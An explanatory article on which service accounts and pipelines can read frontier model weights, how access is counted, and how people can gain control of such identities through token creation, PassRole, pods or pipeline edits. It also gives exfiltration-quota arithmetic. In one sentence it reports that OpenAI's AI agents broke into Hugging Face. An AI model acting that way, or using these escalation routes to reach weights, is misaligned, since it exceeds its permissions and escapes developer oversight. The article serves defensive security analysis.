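# Machine identities that can read frontier model weights, and the people who control them

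## How software comes to hold the right to read model weights

After training, a large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus some code that does arithmetic with them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes weights as sequences of numbers stored in a file, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the word in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* for every parameter that a model learns in training. It puts the storage for a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, in the terabytes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and a developer may save many during training and one more at the end.

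Training is the main expense of a frontier model, and a thief who obtains the weights avoids it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the copy, the thief needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and some computing power, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it guards weights in particular because a thief could run the model on outside machines, where the company's monitoring and safeguards don't reach.

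People seldom need to read a frontier model's weights, but software needs to constantly. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the developer Anthropic, explains why. Producing an answer means multiplying the user's input by the weights, and the hardware that does this needs them unencrypted. Techniques for calculating on encrypted numbers exist, but according to the paper they are too immature for models of this size. Training and serving therefore always involve software that can read the weights, and somebody has to give that software permission.

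### Identity, credential and permission

In cloud systems, an identity is an account to which the system can grant rights. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (Yi, 2024), a bachelor's thesis about Amazon's cloud, AWS, counts anything that can read or modify assets there as an identity. This is usually a person who logs in, but sometimes a program. A program's account is a machine identity. The most common form is the service account, a named account under which a program runs.

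A credential is what an identity presents to prove itself. A person might type a password and touch a security key, while a program sends an access key, a token or a certificate. A permission is a rule about what the identity may do once the system has recognised it. Yi explains that a rule on AWS has an effect (allow or deny), an action, a resource and an optional condition. A rule that lets a training job load a checkpoint would allow it to read from a named storage bucket, perhaps only if the request comes from a certain network. AWS refuses any request that no rule allows.

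Administrators can attach access rules to the identity or to the resource. Yi recommends attaching them to the resource when files are too large to duplicate. In Yi's example, a company keeps its AI model parameters in one bucket, and a policy on that bucket lists the accounts that may fetch them. Finding every account that can read a checkpoint therefore requires checking the rules on both the accounts and the bucket.

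A weight-read right is permission to read the weights themselves, in a form that could be copied. If the developer keeps the file encrypted, the full right requires two permissions, one to open the file and one to obtain the decryption key. An account with only the first gets unreadable data.

### The life of a checkpoint

OpenAI and Anthropic have each described parts of the path a checkpoint takes from training to the customer, without naming the accounts that handle it. The table shows the generic pattern for cloud infrastructure. A developer may merge or skip some of these steps.

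| Step | Machine identity | What it must be able to read | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training job saves the checkpoint | The training job's service account | Earlier checkpoints, in order to resume after a crash | The whole training run |
| A copying job moves it to another site | The copying job's service account | The complete file at the source | The transfer, though the permission may stay for the next one |
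| An evaluation job tests the model | The evaluation job's service account, or that of a model server which the job queries | The full weights if the job loads them; only the model's answers if it queries a server | The test |
| A pipeline packages and releases it | The deployment pipeline's account | The full weights if the pipeline converts or encrypts them; otherwise a sealed file | Each release |
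| A serving orchestrator starts programs that load it | The service account of those programs | The full weights, unencrypted at the moment of loading | As long as the model is on offer |

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) gives a fairly detailed public description of the training step. OpenAI runs its research on Microsoft's Azure cloud and uses Kubernetes, a common system for starting and managing programs across many machines, which runs each program under a service account. Role-based rules limit what the programs may do, and access to the storage that holds weights requires authentication and authorisation through Azure. Researchers need approval from several parties to access that storage, and their access expires after an undisclosed period unless someone renews it.

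The post covers software much more briefly. OpenAI keeps credentials and other secrets in a key management service, and "only authorized workloads and users" can retrieve them. Workloads are running programs, so both software and people can hold access. OpenAI does not say how a workload becomes authorised or whether its authorisation ever lapses.

Anthropic similarly requires any employee who needs access to weights to authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires. This rule is for employees, and a training job that crashes and automatically reloads its last checkpoint can't touch a security key, so it presumably reads the weights under a permission that somebody approved earlier and that is still in force. A reinforcement-learning run, in which the model learns from its own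 scored attempts, adds more programs that read the weights, because producing the attempts requires loading the current weights.

Developers have published least about the copying step, but the job must be able to read weights at the source and write them at the destination. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict what leaves the environments where they keep weights. OpenAI blocks traffic to every internet destination that isn't on an approved list. Anthropic limits the rate at which data can flow out, so that transferring terabytes would take long enough for security staff to have a chance to notice. A legitimate copy between sites may have to pass the same controls. If so, the copying job's account needs an approved destination and a high rate limit as well as the right to read weights, which would make it an unusually powerful account. Yi's single shared bucket avoids the need for a copying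 job, but it means that more accounts read from one place.

An evaluation job that only sends questions and scores answers doesn't need to read the weights, because it can query a server that has already loaded the model. A test that fine-tunes the model or inspects its internal activity needs more access. RAND observes that most uses of weights don't require flexible read access to the full set, and recommends interfaces that make copying hard.

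OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) comes closest to showing which arrangement developers use for evaluations. OpenAI published it in August, after its AI agents had broken into the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and described new isolation rules for training and evaluation workloads. Among the changes, OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced "standing privileges", which are permissions an account holds all the time instead of for one task. So some accounts in the research environment had held more permanent rights than OpenAI now thinks wise. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of those rights covered weights.

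The deployment pipeline (CI/CD) comes next. It automatically builds, tests and releases software. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe controls on their pipelines, though the descriptions concern code more than weights. OpenAI limits who can create, open or trigger its infrastructure pipelines, because a pipeline can access secrets, and it requires several approvals before new code enters the branch it deploys from. Anthropic verifies signatures on what its build pipeline produces.

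Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a provisioning step that encrypts the finished model's weights under a key in a key management service (KMS). The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary cloud storage. *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, from the software vendor Red Hat, takes the same approach. The publisher encrypts and signs the weights, then ships them inside a container image, the usual format for distributing cloud software. Later steps can handle the image without being able to read the weights. However, the program that encrypts the weights reads them unencrypted first. An unencrypted copy may also remain in the developer's storage, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying it because it is easier to steal than the encrypted one.

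The serving orchestrator starts the programs that answer customers and replaces them when they fail. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design in which few of those programs need to see the weights. An API server receives the customer's prompt and handles most of the logic. An inference server runs the model, and only this server receives weights. Within it, a small loader program decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator, the specialised chip that does the arithmetic. Everything else on the inference server can send requests to the loader but can't read what it holds. Anthropic called this early research, so it is evidence of how narrow the right to read weights could become, but little evidence of how systems in operation work.

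Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the loader can obtain the decryption key. The loader runs in a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of the machine whose memory even the operating system can't read. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software started there and signs it. The loader sends this signed statement, called an attestation, to the KMS together with a temporary public key. The KMS checks the fingerprint against its policy, encrypts the weights' key with the temporary key and sends it back in a reply that only that running loader can decrypt. In the paper's words, the condition for decryption changes from "knowing the key" to "having authorization in the KMS API policy".

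In this design, the credential is proof of which program is running. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposes giving accelerators their own cryptographic identities and keeping weights encrypted until they reach one of those accelerators. The machine identity would then belong to the chip.

The right to read the weights also lasts longest in serving, because an orchestrator may need to start another copy of the model at any time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for very risky models the developer could keep the KMS offline and connect it only when a program needs to load the weights. That would suit a model with a handful of users, but a model that serves millions probably has to be loaded so often that the KMS would rarely be offline.

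Some of these programs may run at another company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI services as examples of clouds that offer inference, and Anthropic requires its third-party partners to have security controls equivalent to its own. A list of machine identities that covers only the developer's own cloud account would miss those in the partners' accounts.

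### Static keys, short-lived tokens and inference credentials

The simplest credential for a program is a static key, a string of characters that works until somebody revokes it. An engineer can paste it into a configuration file and forget about it, and anyone who later copies the file can act as the service account. The platform can instead issue a short-lived token to the running program on request. The token expires within minutes or hours, so anyone who steals it has little time to use it.

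When a token expires, the permission behind it remains, and the program requests a new token. A service account whose tokens last an hour can therefore hold the right to read weights for years. A developer could truthfully claim that all credentials for its weights are temporary while dozens of service accounts had permanent permission to read them. OpenAI's expiring grants for researchers differ because the permission itself lapses.

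Most credentials for frontier models don't give access to the weights. An inference credential, such as a customer's API key, lets its holder send prompts and receive answers. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's reading of a report by the company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters that block dangerous requests, and Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. A customer with a Fable 5 key gets the filtered model, while an account that can read the weights effectively has both models without any of the filters. Anthropic has millions of users, so a count of "access" that mixed their credentials with weight-read rights wouldn't show how many identities can read the weights.

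### Three counts of who has access

If a developer wants to state how many people can access its weights, the easiest figure to get is the human headcount, the number of people who hold a weight-read right in their own name. Approval systems like those at OpenAI and Anthropic would produce this figure with little extra work, because they record every grant to a person.

The headcount omits every account in the table above. An identity inventory includes them because it lists every identity, human or machine, that holds the right to read the weights. But counting its entries doesn't give the number of people, since one service account may run thousands of copies of a serving program, and one engineer may look after twenty service accounts.

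Each machine identity has controllers, the people who can make it act for them. A controller may impersonate the identity, which means acting with its rights (with or without permission), or may change what it runs. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the chip maker's documentation for confidential computing, suggests who might qualify. It lists cluster, host, storage, network and support teams as having privileged access to the platform, though the technology should prevent them from seeing weights or keys by ordinary administrative means. It also lists threats the technology doesn't stop, including a malicious program from the model's own provider and a compromised administrator of key release. Few of these people would need their own weight-read right to do their jobs.

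The controller count is the number of people who hold a weight-read right themselves or control an identity that does. It includes everyone in the headcount, so it can't be smaller. How much larger it is depends on how many people can alter the training code, the pipeline, the orchestrator's settings or the KMS policy, and a developer has to trace those connections account by account to find out. When a developer says that only a few people can access its weights, which of the three counts is it using, and which should it use?

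## What security policies and standards count

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists. They disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access model weights. Some were adamant that weights can't be secure unless a developer cuts that number drastically, for example to the "low tens". Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND doesn't report how many experts held each view and cites no data for either, so both are informed professional opinions.

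Both camps were arguing about people, and it isn't clear whether they would have included an engineer who maintains the training code but has no permission to open a checkpoint. The detailed benchmarks at the back of the report are more informative because their measures count several different things.

### What RAND's levels count

RAND sorts security into five levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 most opportunistic professionals, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Levels 4 and 5 address state operations. RAND lists the minimum measures a system would need for each level, but warns that the lists are a calibration tool, not a formal standard.

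| Level | Measure | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to weights only for relevant groups of employees | People | None |
| 1 | Log of access to weights | Accounts | None |
| 2 | Record of who and what can reach each resource | Individuals, devices, services, roles and processes | None |
| 3 | Permission to run any code on the weights, with limited output | People | 100 |
| 3 | Output quotas for such work | Accounts or identities | 50, as an example |
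| 3 | Direct access on an isolated network | People | 50 |
| 3 | Ability to copy the weights | People | 20 |
| 3 | Limit on the rate of queries to the model | Credentials | 100 tokens per second, as an example |

The level 1 log shows which account read the weights and when. This is usually enough to identify a member of staff, because level 1 also gives every user their own account and forbids sharing. When a training job reads the weights, the log identifies only the job's service account, so an investigator would need other records to find out who started the job and who last edited it.

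Level 2 comes closest to an identity inventory. RAND wants the security team to keep track of which "individuals, devices, services, roles, and processes" have access to which resources, and to keep removing unnecessary permissions. At this level, "sensitive interactions" include direct access to the weights, as well as interactions with code that can access them and with any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. An engineer who edits the program that loads the weights therefore falls under the same controls as a colleague who opens the weight file. These two measures give a developer most of what it needs to count controllers, but RAND doesn't ask anyone to combine the list of services that can read weights with the records of who edits those services.

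Level 2 requires anyone who performs a sensitive interaction to authenticate with a hardware security key, and to do so again if more than a short period, such as a minute, has passed. Neither this measure nor Anthropic's similar rule for employees has an equivalent for software. Level 2 still lets researchers copy weights to other servers, provided that the developer either blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them. Each copy has its own set of accounts with access, so an inventory of those accounts would be reliable only up to the last search.

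RAND's caps on the number of people start at level 3, the first level meant to withstand insiders. They allow 100 people in total if the groups of 50 and 20 sit entirely within the group of 100, and 170 if nobody belongs to more than one group. Both totals are well above what the strictest experts wanted, though the cap of 20 for copying might count as the low tens.

The 20 people who may copy weights don't include the copying job's service account. RAND instead protects this step by requiring several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each act of copying and agree beforehand on how many copies it may produce.

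Two other rules at level 3 are awkward to apply to software. The first is that no one may have persistent access, so permissions need periodic renewal. A researcher can work with that, but a serving account has to be able to load the model whenever a machine fails. Someone would have to keep renewing its permission, and a developer might well automate the renewal, which would defeat much of the rule's purpose. The second rule bars every third-party service from accessing the weights. Read strictly, it would rule out offering a model through another company's inference platform, although a developer might argue that the platform only hosts software that the developer controls.

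An ordinary access list may also omit people with emergency rights. RAND's interviewees described "break glass" access, which lets some people in operations teams, legal departments or law enforcement reach sensitive material, sometimes including all the relevant encryption keys. RAND is particularly worried about this access because it bypasses many other defences and some of these departments have little technical expertise. A headcount includes such people only if the developer counts unused permissions.

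### Do restricted interfaces make the number matter less?

RAND doesn't take a side in the experts' disagreement. It argues that developers can avoid much of the trade-off between security and productivity by giving people more constrained ways to use the weights. If researchers can work with a model but can't copy it, adding another researcher weakens security less. So at level 3, even authorised users don't normally get direct read access.

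One option is a set of functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For production, the function accepts text and returns only the model's output. Fine-tuning needs two functions. The first accepts an input in numerical form and returns the result from the model's last layer. The second accepts gradients for the last layer, which are numbers that describe how the result should change, and returns the gradients for the input. Researchers can do a good deal of work with these functions without seeing the weights.

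Certifying these functions takes care, because a user can extract the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns one weight at a time. In a subtler example from RAND, an engineer runs the model with a loss function (the score that training tries to reduce) that they chose themselves, and the resulting scores can reveal the weights.

The other two options give researchers more freedom. They can run any code in a secure environment that strictly limits the total output, or work with the weights directly on an isolated network in a room where no storage device may enter or leave.

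This argument is a good one for people who use the weights, but the program behind the certified functions still has to read them, and it runs under a machine identity. A developer that moved all its researchers to such an interface could report that almost no people have read access, apart from those allowed to make copies. The weights would then be about as safe as the interface program, and the people who matter most for security would be those who can change that program.

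RAND's level 3 controls address this by covering "any editing of the code of the weights interface system". At least two people must approve each update to sensitive code, security staff must review sensitive actions before they take effect, and no one may be able to bypass approval by forcing a change through or editing the files directly. RAND also wants any code that touches the weights to be small and simple, with as little outside code as possible. If all of this holds for every program that reads weights, one maintainer acting alone can't do much, and the number of researchers behind the interface does matter less.

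The condition is demanding, though. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows don't fit any of the three options, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model). These tools need full access to the weights. Each one that stays in use leaves an account, and the people who can direct it, outside the restricted interface.

The option with limited output is where the number of accounts matters most, and a little arithmetic shows why. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might get a quota of 1 GB of output a month. If a thief controls several accounts and uses their whole quotas to send out weights, then

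months needed = effective size of the model ÷ (number of accounts × monthly quota).

RAND uses 1 TB as the size of some frontier models in 2024. It advises developers to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of that, because a thief could keep a less precise version of each weight, or take only part of the model, and still have something useful. The table applies the formula to both sizes.

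| Accounts, each with 1 GB a month | Time for 1 TB | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 83 years | About 8 years |
| 50 | 20 months | 2 months |
| 1,000 | 1 month | About 3 days |

The last row shows what could happen if a developer gave every parallel job its own quota. It assumes the accounts use their quotas evenly over the month. If they could use everything on the first day, the theft would be even faster. A cap on people would not prevent this, since one engineer may run hundreds of jobs. This is presumably why RAND puts the limit here on "accounts or identities" and mentions people only in the separate list of caps.

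RAND's illustrative figures are somewhat inconsistent. It suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the weights a year, or 10 GB for a 1 TB model, but 50 researchers using their full quotas could take out 600 GB. It also allows output-limited work for 100 people but proposes, as an example, only 50 accounts with a quota, even though its level 1 rules forbid sharing accounts. RAND offers these numbers as starting points, so the mismatch is a minor fault. But "RAND's limit of 50" could mean either 50 accounts with an output quota or 50 people on an isolated network, so anyone who cites it should say which.

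The experts also disagreed about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work.

### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, is the most detailed attempt to turn RAND's highest level into requirements. It was written for a non-profit task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and it thanks contributors including security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its requirements deal with job positions, programs and chips, and set no maximum number of people or accounts.

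Every position gets one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to the protected models and to "security-critical infrastructure". The top level is for custodians of the weights. Because infrastructure access counts, an engineer who never opens a checkpoint but runs the system that releases keys could be rated near the top. A developer that applied the test thoroughly would have classified many of its controllers, even if it never used that term or counted them.

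Systems that need the weights, such as those for training, inference and interpretability research, must run inside "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated parts of an already isolated network. Only programs on an approved list may run there, and each must first pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Accelerators must prove their identity with keys built into the hardware before they exchange data with one another.

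In such a system the service account matters much less, because access to the weights depends on being an approved program on an approved chip. To misuse that access, a person would have to get a harmful program through testing and signing. Thiergart and colleagues don't ask developers to report how many people could do that, although that number would probably be more informative than the number of weight custodians.

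They also point out that, even with a list of approved programs, an attacker who controls the host computer may be able to combine permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. RAND's function that returns one weight at a time has the same problem. Possible remedies are to have the chip's firmware check the order of operations, or to allow only larger routines that somebody has verified as a whole. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current accelerators lack mechanisms to prevent such sequences.

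Operations on the weights require authorisation from two people, including at least one top-level custodian. The developer decides which operations the rule covers. Covering every reload after a crash would hardly be practical, because custodians would have to be available at all hours. More likely, two people would approve a program and its configuration once, and the program could then read the weights as often as it needed to without further approval. The signatures would then identify only who approved the program.

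One protection in the draft does not depend on any count. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, whoever or whatever is sending it, and anything larger than the limit allows must travel on encrypted physical media. People carrying drives between sites would largely replace the network copying job and its unusually powerful account, and a human headcount captures such people fairly well. However, Thiergart and colleagues concede that the rule could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

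Version 0.1 contains no control specifically for service accounts. This omission means little because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and developers are expected to add most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

### What counts as "authorised access"

Developers' own policies tend to rely on the word "authorised". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve developers' policies and summarises weight security as measures against access by "unauthorized actors". An actor could be a person, a company or a program. If an engineer without permission to read weights changes a job that has that permission, the job's request to the storage system is still properly authorised, and only someone who knows about the change could tell that anything was wrong.

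A public argument in 2025 about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's security measures to what its models can do, showed how much such wording can matter. ASL-3, the security standard then in force for Anthropic's more dangerous models, did not have to withstand "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as those with persistent access, or the ability to request "time-limited access", to "systems that process model weights".

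A critic took those words literally. Managers and executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the data centres where Anthropic's models operate. The critic argued that these people can more or less walk up to machines that process the weights, and can probably log into accounts on them. Either they count as sophisticated insiders, in which case Anthropic had excluded a large group of outsiders, some of them at competing companies, from the threats it promised to resist, or its security had to be good enough to stop them, which the critic doubted.

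An Anthropic employee replied that he had understood the phrase to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He had asked around but still wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently. He didn't believe that thousands of people at the partner companies had such authorisation, and thought that more people inside Anthropic than outside it would meet the definition. He also said that a person with authorised access may still be unable to steal the weights, so the size of the authorised group doesn't show how well a developer is protected against it. It seemed to him that Anthropic met its standard for protection against partner staff who had physical access to the machines but no authorisation, though he added that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details.

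The critic replied that authorisation is irrelevant to who could steal the weights, because a thief is willing to act without it. The critic estimated that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and a motive to obtain the weights, depending on whom Anthropic had authorised at its partners. Neither side had a documented figure, and their informal estimates, "not thousands" and "hundreds, maybe tens", referred to different groups.

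Someone else in the discussion objected that being near a server isn't the same as having access to its data. Amazon built its Nitro system, the hardware and software under its cloud servers, without any mechanism for its own staff to read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have often defeated it. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues give the critic some support by observing that commercial threat models for confidential computing on accelerators exclude physical attacks. Both claims can be true, because a cloud company can shut out an administrator who works through the normal tools and still have trouble stopping a skilled team with unrestricted physical access to the rack.

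Under the employee's reading, the count is roughly the human headcount. Under the critic's reading, it may be larger even than the controller count, because it includes people who can touch a machine but can't make its software do anything for them. To calculate it, Anthropic would need to know a great deal about its partners' buildings and staff. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the disputed version no longer applies. Readers of any company's access figure still have to ask whether it covers access to the weights or to the machines that process them, and how an outsider could check it.

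### The case for counting people

It makes sense that so many of these rules are about people, because a developer can interview, background-check, train and take to court a person but not a service account. At level 3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or sensitive systems. It also recommends making employees aware that the developer will aggressively prosecute tampering. Colleagues can also notice warning signs in a person, such as money troubles, that a service account would never show. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40 percent of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

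This kind of scrutiny is expensive and intrusive, so the number of people who need it matters. In the SL5 draft, staff at every sensitivity level fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. At the top two levels, the developer also interviews the person and their referees. The most sensitive staff are screened again every 13 months and accept restrictions that continue after they leave. A company that could do this properly for thirty people would struggle to do it for three thousand. Thiergart and colleagues also think that vetting by private companies has inherent limits and that developers may need government help, which is another reason to rely on as few people as possible.

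A headcount is also harder to distort than an inventory of accounts, because people can't be merged the way accounts can. An administrator can merge ten service accounts into one and report a reduction of nine, even though the remaining account has the combined rights of all ten and is more dangerous than any of them was.

These are strong arguments for counting people, but they don't show that a developer should count only those with a permission in their own name. The engineer who can rewrite the loader program can be vetted, trained and prosecuted just as easily as the researcher on the access list. RAND's six-monthly screening already extends to staff with access to "any sensitive systems". RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a guide to protecting many kinds of AI system, covers an even wider group, "all privileged operators whose accesses and decisions directly influence system security".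 The rules on whom to vet therefore extend well beyond people with named access to the weights, while the best-known proposed number, the low tens, refers to people with authorisation.

The narrow headcount is enforceable because everyone can agree on what a list of approvals contains, whereas people will argue about who really controls a training job. A manager who has to justify each name will probably remove some, so a developer with 500 names on the list would do well to start there. But a hard cap also gives managers an incentive to take researchers off the list without reducing their access. The easiest way to do this is to run a researcher's jobs under a service account while still letting the researcher start and edit them, which lowers the headcount by one but leaves the researcher able to reach the weights.

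## How people can act through a machine identity

A service account can give people a way round an access list because, as Google Cloud's guide to service accounts explains, it is both a principal and a resource. An administrator can give it rights over something else, such as a storage bucket, because it is a principal, and can give people rights over the account itself because it is a resource. A developer can build the identity inventory from the rights over the weights bucket, but to find the controllers, the developer also has to look up who has rights over each account in that inventory and over the programs and machines that use the account.

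The documentation of AWS, Google Cloud, Kubernetes and GitHub (a service where companies store code and run pipelines) describes six ways to gain this kind of control. The last column of the table is inferred from the purpose of each permission, because companies divide the work differently.

| How a person gains control | Example of a permission or setting | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the credential | A service account key, or write access to a repository that stores one | Engineers who set up the program |
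| Requesting a token | Google Cloud's Service Account Token Creator role, or permission to assume a role on AWS | Engineers who sometimes need higher rights |
| Running a program under the identity | PassRole on AWS, Service Account User on Google Cloud, or pod creation in Kubernetes | Researchers who launch jobs, platform engineers |
| Changing what the program runs | The right to merge code into the branch that a pipeline deploys | The program's developers and reviewers |
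| Administering permissions, logins or secrets | Permission to edit a service account's policy on Google Cloud | Security and IT staff |
| Administering the machine | Remote login, or node access in Kubernetes | Cluster operators, on-call engineers |

### Holding the credential

On Google Cloud, a service account's static key is a file that works without any prior login. The specialised Service Account Key Admin role lets its holder create keys, but so does Editor, a broad role for reading and modifying everything in a project.

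More people may have a key than have permission to create one. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys* describes an engineer who needs a key but lacks permission to create it, so asks a colleague to do it. If the colleague sends the file, both may end up with copies, and another may remain in a download folder. Putting the key into a pipeline exposes it to more people. According to GitHub's *Secure use reference*, anyone with write access to a repository can read all the secrets configured in it. Pipelines also sometimes accidentally log credentials, and Google Cloud's *Best practices for using service accounts in deployment pipelines* warns that people who can't change a pipeline can often read its logs.

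When someone uses a service account key to read or change data, the audit log names the service account, but Google Cloud says there is no reliable way to tell who used the key. If a thief used the model server's key to read a checkpoint, the log entry could look much like the entry for an ordinary model load.

### Requesting a token

A person can also ask the platform for a token that carries the machine identity's rights. On Google Cloud, this requires the Service Account Token Creator role. AWS uses "roles", identities that people and programs assume temporarily, and each role's trust policy lists who may assume it. In Kubernetes, a person with permission to create token requests for service accounts can get such a token, as Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* explains.

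Companies often grant this right on purpose, so that an engineer can work with ordinary permissions and borrow higher ones for a particular task. But it's easy to undercount who has it. An administrator can grant the Token Creator role on a whole project, which covers every service account there, including any added later. Other permissions can have the same result. Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication* points out that a person who can sign data as a service account can use the signature to get a token for it, so searching only for the Token Creator role would miss that person. A service account may also hold this right over another service account, which creates chains that are hard to follow by eye.

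This route can leave the best record of the six, because Google Cloud can log both the service account and the person acting as it. Some services omit the person, though. To log every token request, the developer has to turn on an additional type of log, which Google Cloud keeps for less time by default than its record of administrative changes.

Sometimes people act through a service account without receiving a token. They log in to an internal application, which fetches the data under its own account. RAND's certified functions for working with weights would operate this way. The cloud's log then shows only the application, so Google Cloud advises developers to have the application write its own log entry for each user.

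Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, describe a more thorough solution that their company uses for the internal tools its staff reach through AI assistants. A central gateway checks whether an employee may use a service account before using it for them, and records both the employee and the account in its audit log. An interface to model weights could do the same, so the developer would know who had used it.

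### Running a program under the identity

The trust policy of an AWS role does not have to name any people. In one of AWS's examples, it lists only EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. Someone still has to choose which role a machine uses, and they need the PassRole permission to do so. AWS gives the example of Alice, who is not allowed to do anything in the storage service S3. If she can pass a role with S3 rights to a service that runs her jobs, the service can work in S3 on her behalf. If that role can read a bucket containing model weights, Alice is one of the people who control it, even though neither the bucket's access list nor the role's trust policy names her.

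Besides PassRole, Alice needs permission to start or alter something that uses the role. AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance* covers both launching a new machine with a role and replacing the role on an existing one. An administrator can limit PassRole to named roles. AWS's security blog advises against granting it for all roles, since the holder might then pass any role in the account.

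Google Cloud's equivalent is the Service Account User role, which lets a person attach a service account to a machine or function. Code running there then gets the account's tokens automatically. Google Cloud doesn't call this impersonation, because only the service account authenticates. A list of who can "impersonate" a service account that can read the weights, in Google Cloud's sense, might therefore leave out people with this role.

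Kubernetes runs programs in small units called pods and divides a cluster into namespaces. A pod can run as any service account in its namespace, so permission to create pods there implicitly includes the access of all those accounts. Kubernetes therefore advises administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak. If researchers launch their own jobs in the namespace that contains a weight-reading account, each of them controls that account. OpenAI runs its research on Kubernetes, and how many of its researchers control such an account this way depends on how it divides its namespaces and what extra rules it applies.

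PassRole is a permission, not an operation, so AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, doesn't record its use. The role's name appears in the entry for whatever received it, such as a new function. An investigator who sees the role reading a checkpoint has to identify the machine and then find out who configured it. The configuration may have happened long before the read, since most services are given the role only once, during setup.

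### Changing what the program runs

An engineer with none of these permissions can still direct an identity by editing a program that runs under it. When a pipeline requests a resource, Google Cloud checks the pipeline's service account, not who wrote the code. Google Cloud's reasons are that the author's name on an unsigned change is easy to falsify, and that a person's account in the code repository may not correspond to their cloud account. A pipeline used this way is a confused deputy, the security term for a program that uses its own high privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

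Acting through a pipeline's identity usually requires the right to merge, or add code to, the branch that the pipeline deploys. However, a repository's default settings may let people bypass this requirement. GitHub (2021) warns that, without further rules, someone with write access can make the pipeline use a production credential from a side branch. Reviewers who watch only the main branch would not see the change.

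A program's code also comes from outside its repository, in packages, libraries, container images and scripts that a machine downloads when it starts. GitHub says that a single compromised third-party step in a pipeline could access all the repository's secrets. So the people who can change what a weight-reading program runs may include maintainers who don't work for the developer and don't know that the program uses their code.

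A pipeline can give people access to the weights even if its own account can't read them. Google Cloud notes that such an account may be able to redeploy a machine whose service account has access to confidential data. If the pipeline can replace the model server's loader, the people who control the pipeline also control the loader's account. The attestation design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic would block this unless somebody also changed the list of accepted fingerprints, because the key service rejects any loader whose fingerprint isn't on the list.

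Evidence of who acted is spread over several systems. The repository records the change and its reviewers, the pipeline records the run, and the cloud records only the pipeline's account. Google Cloud advises attaching the run's identifier to every request, because otherwise an investigator may have to match log entries by time. The systems may also delete their logs on different dates. A token from GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline system, can name the person who started the run, but someone else may have written the code.

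### Administering permissions, logins and secrets

People who administer access rules can give themselves the permissions described so far. On Google Cloud, the Owner, Security Admin and Service Account Admin roles include the right to edit a service account's policy, which Google Cloud says amounts to full control over the account. Kubernetes normally stops users from creating roles with more rights than they have themselves, but users with the "escalate" or "bind" permission can bypass this restriction. Members of the system:masters group skip the permission check altogether, so an administrator can't stop them by removing their roles.

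The login system matters just as much. Google Cloud recommends granting rights to groups, so that access changes as people join, move between teams and leave. Whoever manages a group then decides who has access, and an auditor who checked only the service account's policy would see no change even if ten people had joined the group. The login system's super administrators sit above the group managers. According to Google Cloud's *2.1 IAM*, a set of training slides, they choose the Organization Admins, who define access policies. Some of these people may work in general IT and have nothing to do with AI.

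People who manage stored credentials have similar power. On GitHub, one secret can serve many repositories, and an administrator decides which ones may use it. In the confidential-computing designs, people who can edit the key service's policy have the equivalent power.

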